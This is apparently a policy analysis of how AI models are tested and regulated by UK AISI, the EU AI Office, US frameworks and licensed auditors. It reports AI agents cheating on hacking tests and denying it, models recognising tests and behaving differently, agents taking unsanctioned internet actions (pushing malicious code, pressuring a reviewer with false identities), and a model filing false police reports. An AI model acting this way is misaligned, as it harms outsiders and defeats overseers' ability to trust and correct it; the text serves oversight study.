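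AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Five people working full time on Zero Energy for those five months would have spent about 110 person-weeks on it, which is more than the simple model allows for renewing every test in a risk area for a year.

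Once two models succeed every time, their scores can't show which is better, though time and cost still can. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A solved test can therefore show how cheap an attack is becoming, but not how much harder a network the model could break into. UK AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling".

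The models may have succeeded partly because a set-up error let them start further inside the network than UK AISI intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute plans to correct the error and test models from both outside and inside the network. The corrected version should be harder, but nobody knows how long it will stay difficult for models.

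Adding defenders to the tests might help more. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluation company Irregular, reports that the model got a perfect score on two groups of hacking tasks, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to hunt for an intruder, so it left out much of what the models still find difficult.

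Testers can also keep rebuilding a test from recent material. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months. It may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the new ones may be harder.

Either way, the rebuilt test can again distinguish good models from better ones, at least for now, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Testers can link the two by running both versions on the same few models, which adds to the cost of renewal. Keeping tests secret stops models from learning the answers in training, but it would not have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra from solving Zero Energy, which was new at the time.

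### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. The problem is worse for tests of what a model tends to do than for tests of what it can do. A practice network, for example, is fairly obviously an exercise, but the result can still be useful if the model performs as well as it can.

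*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The team, which included two UK AISI researchers, collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. They showed the models transcripts and asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed to come from a real need. They chose up to five questions for each model, because a question that worked well for one could work badly for another.

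Each model's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

The study measures what models can recognise when asked, which may be more than they notice unprompted. It also assumes that they answer honestly. Conversations written by Anthropic's Claude models looked more like real use to every model, so a tester who collected many of them could get a misleading score.

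Models sometimes mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research. In one evaluation of its behaviour, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few such remarks in its own tests and treated the count as a minimum.

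The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one experiment in which adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. Another team tried similar edits on open-weight models and found at most small effects on the models' answers. The effect may depend on the model and the behaviour, so an institute would have to check each new model.

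Recognition can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

Several remedies exist, and none is complete:

- Testers can make a test look more like ordinary use, for example by starting from real conversations. This needs a supply of realistic private data, and newer models are better at spotting what is artificial.
- Researchers can alter a model's internal activity so that it acts as if it were with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which this worked, on a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. An institute would need access to the model's internals, which developers rarely give.
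- Testers can publish a recognition score beside each safety result, as Li and colleagues recommend. Their software works with Inspect, so this would be fairly cheap.
- Testers can narrow the conclusion. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that ends in a restricted claim, such as that a model behaved well in tests it could probably recognise.

One outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to detect that it was being tested. That was honest, but it gave officials little they could use. A claim with stated limits would usually be more useful, provided that ministers and companies repeated the limits too.

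### Judging agents by their steps

An agent can also reach the right result in an unacceptable way, as in Sayash Kapoor's flight-booking example. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that testers must examine the full record of an agent's inputs, actions and results. Several of the team work at UK AISI.

Researchers examined 13 models on an airline test in which an agent serves a simulated customer and has to follow the company's policy. They looked for tasks that nearly every model failed, especially those on which the better models did worse than the weaker ones. Two AI models then read the records and judged whether the agent had deserved to fail, and the researchers checked the questions by hand.

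Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had official answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the marking. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40%, so the original scores had badly understated the models' abilities.

The records also showed that customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar scores. An airline that chose between them by score could have picked GPT-4 Turbo and lost money on refunds.

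Asking an agent what it did is less reliable than reading the record of its actions. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five frontier models UK AISI caught cheating on hacking tasks in July 2026 did not admit it when asked.

The record of a test run can be millions of tokens long, which makes it expensive to read, and an AI model that reads it may make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than completing the task, and that reading a few records closely can be more useful than extra runs. This is convincing for a clear event such as an improper refund, but less so for deception, where two careful people may disagree about what the agent was doing.

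In the simple model, two extra weeks of reading for each model in each area would add 100 person-weeks, or a little over two people's work for a year. That is little compared with the work of renewing the tests. But developers would have to share enough of the record, including the model's instructions and reasoning, and they may worry about revealing trade secrets. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving access only to independent evaluators.

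### Before and after the launch

Retesting later versions of a model, as UK AISI did with Mythos Preview, also takes staff. If the institute fully tested six versions a year of each of ten models, $M$ would be 60 and it would need 52 people. If it spent six weeks per area on each model's first version and one week on each later version, it would need about 24.

A short retest can miss a new ability, so it should include at least one test that the previous version failed. OpenAI runs a narrower check on safeguards, testing whether GPT-6 Astra can withstand jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. This shows whether old weaknesses have returned, but not whether there are new ones.

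A model's riskiest use may come before its launch, during the months of internal use that UK AISI's directors described in their November letter. An agent inside a company may be able to change the company's code or run experiments, and may have fewer safeguards than the public version. After its own testing incident that summer, UK AISI concluded that agents in such settings could cause harm, as could people misusing public models.

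A test shortly before launch comes too late to prevent this. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, and that the company monitors everything its agents do, including their reasoning. The evaluation comes early enough, but the company would be judging its own model when its researchers want to start using it.

Outside testers have some suitable methods. For example, Robert Kirk and Alexandra Souly, the two UK AISI researchers who worked on *EvalDetectBench*, have also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. But a realistic test of this kind would need details of the tools and permissions that a company gives its agents.

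An access agreement could start the testing period at a model's first substantial internal use instead of its public launch. Companies would reasonably object to handing over every experimental version, since many never leave the laboratory and no institute could test them all. The agreement could be limited to versions that can act on important systems without a person's approval. An institute would still depend on the company to say when a version met that condition, unless it could inspect the company's internal records.

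### When a test harms outsiders

Testing dangerous abilities can be dangerous. In its August 2026 report on the hacking exercise that it had to stop, UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, but these runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

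In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert.

Testers had given the agents internet access to imitate a human attacker, so the agents hadn't broken out of their sandbox. The testers had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits, but agents also overstepped in some runs with the right instructions. The institute acknowledged that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for older models and had not reviewed that judgement quickly enough.

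At Anthropic, by contrast, the internet connection was open by mistake. An institute therefore needs a technical check that connections meant to be closed are closed, and a written justification whenever testers want an open one. Neither protection should depend on the model behaving well. Live monitoring is just as important, because UK AISI's agents began misbehaving three days before a general security alert revealed it.

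More testing also means more chances for an accident. An institute needs about 300 runs to be fairly sure of catching an ability that appears in one run in 100, and an equally rare dangerous action has a 95% chance of happening at least once in those runs. Institutes therefore need stronger containment as they increase the number of runs to improve their statistics.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how much the incident disrupted testing. The institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests afterwards, and several of its teams worked on security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It was ready to resume most of its testing around 1 October, about nine weeks after the discovery. That is a fifth of the working year in the simple model, though the institute could still test GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment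 in September.

Security also adds proportionally more work for small institutes. Five permanent security staff would add 220 person-weeks a year, which is 28% more work for the institute that tests ten models but only 10% more for the one that tests 60. Several countries could share a secure testing site to spread the cost, if developers and security services trusted all of them.

Stricter containment also makes tests less realistic. UK AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which a real attacker would have. A simulated internet with copies of useful websites could restore some realism, but someone would have to build it and keep it up to date.

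Legal responsibility is harder to divide. If an agent damages a stranger's computer during a test, the cause may be the model, the institute's instructions, a contractor's network or all three. A victim in Britain or the United States would normally have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. UK AISI's report would make a similar failure harder to excuse, because evaluators now know such behaviour is possible.

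The institute, the developer and any contractor should agree before a test who can stop it, who will warn the victims and who will pay them. Governments could promise to compensate outsiders first and divide the cost with the other parties later. Otherwise a small business might have to sue a government and an AI company to recover a modest loss. This promise would make testing more expensive, but it would also give the government a financial reason to insist on good containment.

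### What automation can take over

Software can run and mark tests, draft new versions of a task, and search long records for signs of trouble. Raconteur reports that UK AISI's tests of 22 models included 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards or perform forbidden tasks. A person who spent one minute checking each attempt would need 30,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work.

In the simple model, halving the time each test takes reduces the staff needed from 18 to about 15 for ten AI models, and from 52 to 32 for 60. Halving the work of renewing tests saves about six people in both cases. An institute with few AI models to test would therefore gain more from tools that help people build tests than from tools that run them.

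But an AI model may not write good tests for a more capable one. It may set tasks that are too easy, or make mistakes in the official answers like those in the airline test. If the same company built both models, they may also share blind spots. People still have to check that a task can be solved and that solving it is relevant to the harm in question.

Automated reading has a similar weakness when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain a dangerous action, and an AI reader catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless runs. People then have to read only 590 records instead of 10,000, although just 95 of the 590 contain a dangerous action.

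The five dangerous runs that the reader missed are now mixed in with 9,410 others. If staff checked 200 of all these runs at random, they would have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the five. They would do better to plant records of known misbehaviour and count how many the reader misses, although this wouldn't show whether the reader would catch a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

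Automation can't replace trials that measure whether a model helps people do something dangerous, because those need human participants. Officials also have to decide which harms to test for, how much risk a test may impose on outsiders, and whether a result justifies a warning. An AI model can help them prepare those decisions, but it would be unwise to let a company's model make the final decision on whether that company's next model is dangerous.

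## Testing by a public body with legal powers

Better tests achieve little if a company can refuse to take them. Regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power usually have seven powers that a voluntary AI programme lacks, or has only while the company consents:

- to be told that a model exists, and when something has gone wrong with it
- to demand access to the model and information about it
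- to set the time allowed for testing
- to publish the findings
- to require changes
- to delay a release or take a model off the market
- to fine a company that doesn't comply

The table compares the position in late 2026.

| Power | European Union | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be told | Developers must report models above a computing threshold, and serious incidents | The White House demands incident reports but has named no penalty | By agreement |
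| Access and information | Yes, including the model's weights | By agreement | By agreement |
| Time allowed | The Commission sets the deadline for giving access | Up to 30 days, by agreement | By agreement |
| Publication | No duty to publish an evaluation; business secrets stay confidential | No duty, and the framework itself is secret | UK AISI publishes because ministers want it to |
| Changes | Yes | No | No |
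| Delay or withdrawal | Yes | Not under the framework, though officials have used export controls | No |
| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No | No |

### How the EU would test a model

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address *systemic risks*, large-scale harms such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

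A developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to launch a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the law doesn't oblige it to. The European Commission's *Article 92*, the part of the AI Act on evaluations, and the rest of the Act set out roughly this sequence:

1. The developer notifies the Commission when the computing used to train a model passes a set threshold.
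2. Officials request documents. They may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.
3. The AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then open an evaluation if the documents don't settle whether the developer is obeying the law, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A warning from the Commission's scientific panel can prompt such an investigation.
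4. The Commission tells the developer what access it wants, why, by when, and what fines apply if the developer refuses.
5. Officials or outside experts test the model.
6. If they find a serious problem, the Commission can demand better safeguards, restrict the model, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

The EU's rules on access go much further than the published British or American agreements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for the weights, the source code, the machines that run the model, and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. They can also specify how fast the model must respond and how many requests it must handle, so that a developer can't slow a test by limiting computing power.

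The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. A company that could read the testers' questions might train its next model on them, and if they concerned weapons, it might learn things that governments want to keep secret.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing on its behalf, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list, or directly from its scientific panel. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Having worked for a developer doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably wise when so few people can do this work. The developer can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

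Before the Commission can fine a company, it has to send its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply in writing. The company can see the documents that the findings mention, with other firms' secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the full file, and they can't pass it on to the company.

The Commission can act before any of that if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, but only if it has evidence that the company appears to have broken the Act. A dangerous model from a developer that had followed every rule would therefore be harder to stop, though such cases should be rare because the duty to reduce systemic risks is broad.

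Recall is a weak remedy for open-weight models. The Commission could stop companies from offering such a model in the EU, but anyone who had already downloaded it would still have a copy. Testing before release therefore matters most for these models, but the Act does not guarantee it.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The 24th is more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents AI developers before the AI Office.

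Some of the requests went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models and asked about safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name these developers. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

The letters were headed "Simple request for information", which is confusing. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but adds that companies don't have to answer a "simple" request about an AI *system* (a product built on a model), though they can be fined for a false answer. For the models themselves, the Act allows fines for not answering as well, so a developer would be unwise to assume from the heading that a reply is optional.

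By mid-September the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German article based on reporting by the technology site Heise. A Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), officials wanted to know how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. They also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

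By late November, all of this was still correspondence, and there was no public sign that the AI Office had used its power to evaluate a model, so nobody knows how well the procedure works. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and has taken part in the international network's joint exercises. UK AISI has far more experience of testing unreleased models, though it has none of these powers.

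Several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders. Uuk reports that they want the Commission to follow its letters with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what developers declare, such as how much computing power they used and the results of their own evaluations. The second request seems more urgent, because fines won't deter false declarations if officials can't detect them.

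The AI Office has other ways to learn about problems. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox through which a developer's engineers and contractors can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer. The public also has a complaints form, but it doesn't cover the duties of model developers.

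### The American framework that nobody can read

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary system. Under one of its clauses, officials can't treat the section on frontier models as permission to require a licence or approval before release.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models are "covered frontier models". The director must consult other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, and bases the decision on a classified test of hacking ability. The commerce secretary consults on the design of the framework through the head of NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

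Under this definition, a model that was unusually good at designing viruses but mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, so the framework wouldn't apply to it. CAISI's agreements can still cover biology but, like the framework, they are voluntary.

A participating company can ask whether its model qualifies and lend it to the government. The company then works with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model before everyone else. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it sets up an extensive system for classified testing and review before release. A later president who wanted compulsory testing would already have much of that system, but probably not the legal power to use it on an unwilling company.

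Officials finished the framework in August but would not disclose who had seen it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. They then briefed a handful of companies and told them the framework would stay private, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Some people in the industry feared that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

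Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The White House science office released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out almost everything of substance. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

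American developers had a firmer duty under the Biden order that Trump revoked. In January 2024 some of them began sending the Commerce Department their safety test results before release, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The department would not say which companies had to report. It later proposed a formal rule that also covered training, ownership of model weights and cybersecurity, according to FedScoop's *Commerce proposes new requirements for AI developers, cloud providers*.

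The Trump administration returned to compulsory reporting in October 2026, at least in words. Anthropic had told the authorities about several new incidents. One of its models had filed 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, and Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. The leaders of Trump's Super Intelligence Force responded that it was "not optional" for AI companies to promptly disclose all incidents involving their models and repair the damage.

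*AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, relays Axios' observation that the statement set out no means of enforcement and no penalties. It is therefore hard to call the statement a legal mandate. Companies may obey it anyway, since the same administration restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June and could do so again. But they can't know how quickly they have to report, or whether a visa form that nobody processed is serious enough to report.

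### Britain's promises

On 12 October the British government said it was "examining stronger legal protections", but did not say what they might be. According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, also confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating the latest models, following work with their developers and the American government. So the White House's framework had not then ended Britain's access to American models.

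The National Agentic Security Unit, which the October Budget funded, would need records of a rogue agent's actions and instructions. For an American model, most of those records would be on an American company's computers. Ministers have not said whether the unit will have a legal right to them. Without that right, it would have to ask the company for them.

Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a British hospital that suffered a serious attack by a runaway agent might have to report it within 24 hours. Nothing ministers have announced so far would place an equivalent duty on the agent's developer.

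Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in September, calling for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. If ministers accepted the proposal, they would have to decide whether UK AISI should become the regulator, join it or stay outside it.

### Should the tester also be the regulator?

People who want binding rules disagree about whether the body that does the testing should also hold the legal powers. The case for a single body is mostly practical. The people who found a danger understand it best, and they could act the same day instead of explaining it to another office. Countries also struggle to find enough testers for one body, let alone two.

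Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) suggests a new agency that would combine company testing, outside audits and government authority. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, told Axios that companies should work alongside "some kind of regulatory involvement to keep the companies honest". Helen Toner, who heads a Georgetown University research centre and once sat on OpenAI's board, also favoured a middle ground between government and company control.

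Others would keep the institute as a technical adviser and give the powers to a separate regulator, because companies share more with people who can't punish them. Some evidence supports this. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list multiple weaknesses found by UK AISI. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI has also lobbied to preserve CAISI's role, which a company seems very unlikely to do for an office that had just fined it.

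But the evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic twice declined to submit a model in September, although UK AISI couldn't have punished the company. In the United States, testing is already not fully separate from regulation, because the Commerce Department contains CAISI and also imposed the June export restrictions. It is also impossible to tell from the voluntary programmes how much companies hold back. The AI Office's first evaluations should be more informative, particularly if a developer voluntarily gives the same model to UK AISI.

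Fines alone don't stop companies from hiding problems. In a hypothetical example, a company with a turnover of €40 billion finds a serious flaw shortly before a launch. Reporting it would mean a delay costing €100 million. The largest possible fine for hiding it is 3% of turnover, or €1.2 billion, but if the company thinks it has only a 5% chance of being caught, the expected fine is €60 million, so hiding the flaw is cheaper. Doubling the chance of detection to 10% raises the expected fine to €120 million, which makes reporting cheaper.

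A regulator needs testers and records at least as much as it needs large fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the EU's first year of enforcement. He also thought an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a one-off penalty.

### What aviation suggests

American aviation uses both arrangements, for different jobs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules, approves new aircraft designs and can ground a plane. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. It can demand records and testimony, and it publishes its findings, but it can't fine an airline or ground a plane. The transport secretary has 90 days to reply to any recommendation the NTSB sends to the secretary.

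A crash near Washington in December 1974 offers some support for keeping the tester separate from the regulator. An airliner approaching the airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

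The FAA set up a scheme for reporting such near misses, and in 1976 it had NASA take over running it, because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes the names from the reports. A pilot who reports an accidental breach of the rules within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the breach involved a crime or an accident.

Under a similar scheme for testing incidents, UK AISI might have learned of Anthropic's July 2026 discovery before the institute's own agents attacked outsiders.

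Aviation gives much less support for leaving checks *before release* to a body without legal powers, because no airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has approved the design. But legal power doesn't guarantee good testing. The FAA could have refused to approve the 737 MAX, but Boeing's own employees did much of the approval work on its behalf, and FAA officials didn't understand the flight-control software well enough to see a reason to refuse. That software later contributed to two crashes, in which 346 people died.

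The comparison has limits. Engineers can predict how a wing will behave much better than anyone can predict how a new model will. A model may also be in use for only a few months, whereas an airliner stays in service for decades, so if a regulator took as long over each model as the FAA takes over an aircraft, models would be obsolete by the time they were approved.

It would be sensible to split the powers between two bodies. An institute could have a legal right to gain access, obtain information and publish its findings, as the NTSB has for crashes, while a separate regulator decided on changes, delays and fines. The regulator would have to respond publicly to the institute's warnings by a deadline. Companies that promptly reported an honest mistake would not be fined, but could still be ordered to fix it.

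This would still be slower. If testers found something alarming two days before a launch, the regulator might not understand it in time. Parliament or Congress could let the institute impose a hold of, say, ten days that ended automatically unless the regulator extended it. Companies would dislike even that, and some might share less because of it, but with a legal right to the records, the institute would no longer depend entirely on what they chose to share.

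H.R. 9363 would separate testing from regulation in the wrong way. The draft would bar governments from using information that a developer gave CAISI about an activity to regulate that activity, which could stop a regulator from acting on a danger that the testers had found. Aviation rules protect people who report a mistake from punishment, but the FAA can still fix the fault.

### Delay

Some companies wanted a 14-day wait instead of the 90 days in an early draft of the June order, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. For a company that releases six versions a year, with a full wait before each, the waits would total 84 days at 14 days each, 180 at 30 and 540 at 90. With 90-day waits, the company would finish new versions faster than the testers could clear them, unless the reviews overlapped.

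David Sacks, an investor and White House adviser, has warned that an overzealous process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, Hindustan Times reported. A delay can also make people less safe. Models that find weaknesses in software help defenders as well as attackers, so a hospital might spend the weeks of delay with a flaw in its software that the new model would have found.

A fixed time limit answers much of this objection. The company could release the model when the time ran out unless the regulator had given written reasons for stopping it. Shorter retests for small updates would help too. The June order also partly helps defenders by letting trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive a model before the public does. But somebody has to choose those partners, and a small hospital is less likely to be chosen than a large bank.

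### Innovation and new companies

Critics also fear that compulsory testing would protect the biggest developers, because a company with 20 employees can't afford a department to deal with regulators, as OpenAI can. A high threshold for testing would exempt most small developers, since few of them can train a model capable enough to reach it. The EU's fines could still be severe for a smaller company that crossed the threshold. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover below €500 million could be fined more than 3% of it.

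Voluntary review can favour large companies too. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House showed its framework to large companies and mostly left out open-source developers. A newcomer could plan for a published rule, even a strict one, much more easily than for a rule that only its competitors had read.

Support for binding oversight extends beyond the industry's opponents. A group of Republican politicians wrote to Trump in May asking for "potentially dangerous" systems to require government approval, according to ITPro. Anthropic has proposed that developers should have to test their models for four kinds of risk, publish a summary of the results and a risk report at least every six months, and tell the government about critical safety incidents soon after they happen. Under this proposal, companies would still be the first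 to test their own models, so officials would need a right of access to check the results.

### Secrecy and the security agencies

The White House has an obvious reason to keep some things secret, because a published hacking test would show attackers what to try and developers what to train for. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* also defends the secrecy, arguing that the science is so young that there is little to hide and that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive abilities.

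That defence also points to a conflict of interest. An intelligence agency that learns of a model able to break into foreign networks may want to use it, and may prefer that the weaknesses it finds stay unrepaired. The NSA also defends American systems, and the June order creates a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs. But the NSA still has an interest in hacking, and its director decides which models the framework covers.

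Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that outsiders can't tell whether officials approved a model on its merits or because its developer has friends in government. The same problem arises when officials block a model, as they did with Anthropic's. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He overstates the legal position, since companies can decline to take part, but a company that has seen a competitor lose its export markets may not feel free to do so.

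Most of the secrecy isn't necessary for security. Officials could publish the definition of a covered model, the general criteria, the names of the companies that took part, the dates of each review and whether the government asked for changes, while keeping the test questions and successful attacks classified. Attackers and foreign governments would learn little from this information. Legislators could at least see whether the government had reviewed a model before its release, and whether it had treated one developer's models differently from another's.

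## Private auditors and evaluators inside the companies

A government can leave most AI testing to private firms, write the standards they test against, and check their work. Financial auditing in the United States works this way, with private accountants auditing companies and a public board inspecting the accountants. American lawmakers use the term *independent verification organisation* (IVO) for a private body that government licenses or recognises to audit AI developers.

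For such an audit to be useful, someone has to license the auditor, and someone has to choose and pay it. The auditor needs access to the company's models and records, because without it even an honest auditor will find very little. Its report has to reach a person who can act on a bad finding, since even a thorough audit may change nothing if only the client sees the results. An auditor that does poor work also has to lose its licence.

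People can also expect too much of an "audit". Two California laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes and systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could probably complete one from documents and interviews without testing a model.

| Scheme | Who approves and removes auditors | Who chooses the auditor | What it may see | Who gets the findings | After a bad finding |
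|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI | The developer | "Sufficient" company material | CAISI, and state attorneys general who ask | The auditor can refer violations to an attorney general |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | A state agency | The developer, if it wants an audit | What the developer agrees to show | The developer | The report lists repairs, and a court may consider the audit |
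| White House accord | Nobody | The developer | Left open | Left open | No penalty |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | The public, with narrow redactions | Anthropic decides |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI | Material chosen for each assessment | OpenAI, and the public with redactions | OpenAI decides |

### Licensed auditors

The Great American AI Act draft, which would also authorise $100 million for CAISI, sets out the most complete chain from government to auditor to developer. CAISI would license the auditors, and every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three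 Years* (2026) reports that the audits would take place twice a year.

An auditor would check whether the company follows its own published safety framework, and whether the framework is good enough to control catastrophic risks. The second check is more valuable, because a company could faithfully follow a weak framework. CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence, broke the rules or used obsolete methods. The last ground is sensible because tests in this field may become outdated within months.

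The draft is weaker on enforcement. A company would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations, as Transformer points out. Fines for breaking the disclosure rules could reach $1 million a day, which over a full year would be less than 1% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $40 billion. Auditors would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. Immunity would attract more firms to the work, but auditors' main reason to be careful would then be the threat of losing their licence.

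Obernolte and Trahan published the draft in June and never introduced it. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and most Democrats would not accept that. The new Congress may be friendlier to the auditing provisions. But in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators, and a bill normally needs 60 votes to advance and 67 to override a presidential veto.

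California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may carry out covered audits. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an auditor can't review its own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months. SB 813 also creates a higher, optional grade of auditor, the IVO, which must show expertise in AI risk and report its methods and funding to the state each year.

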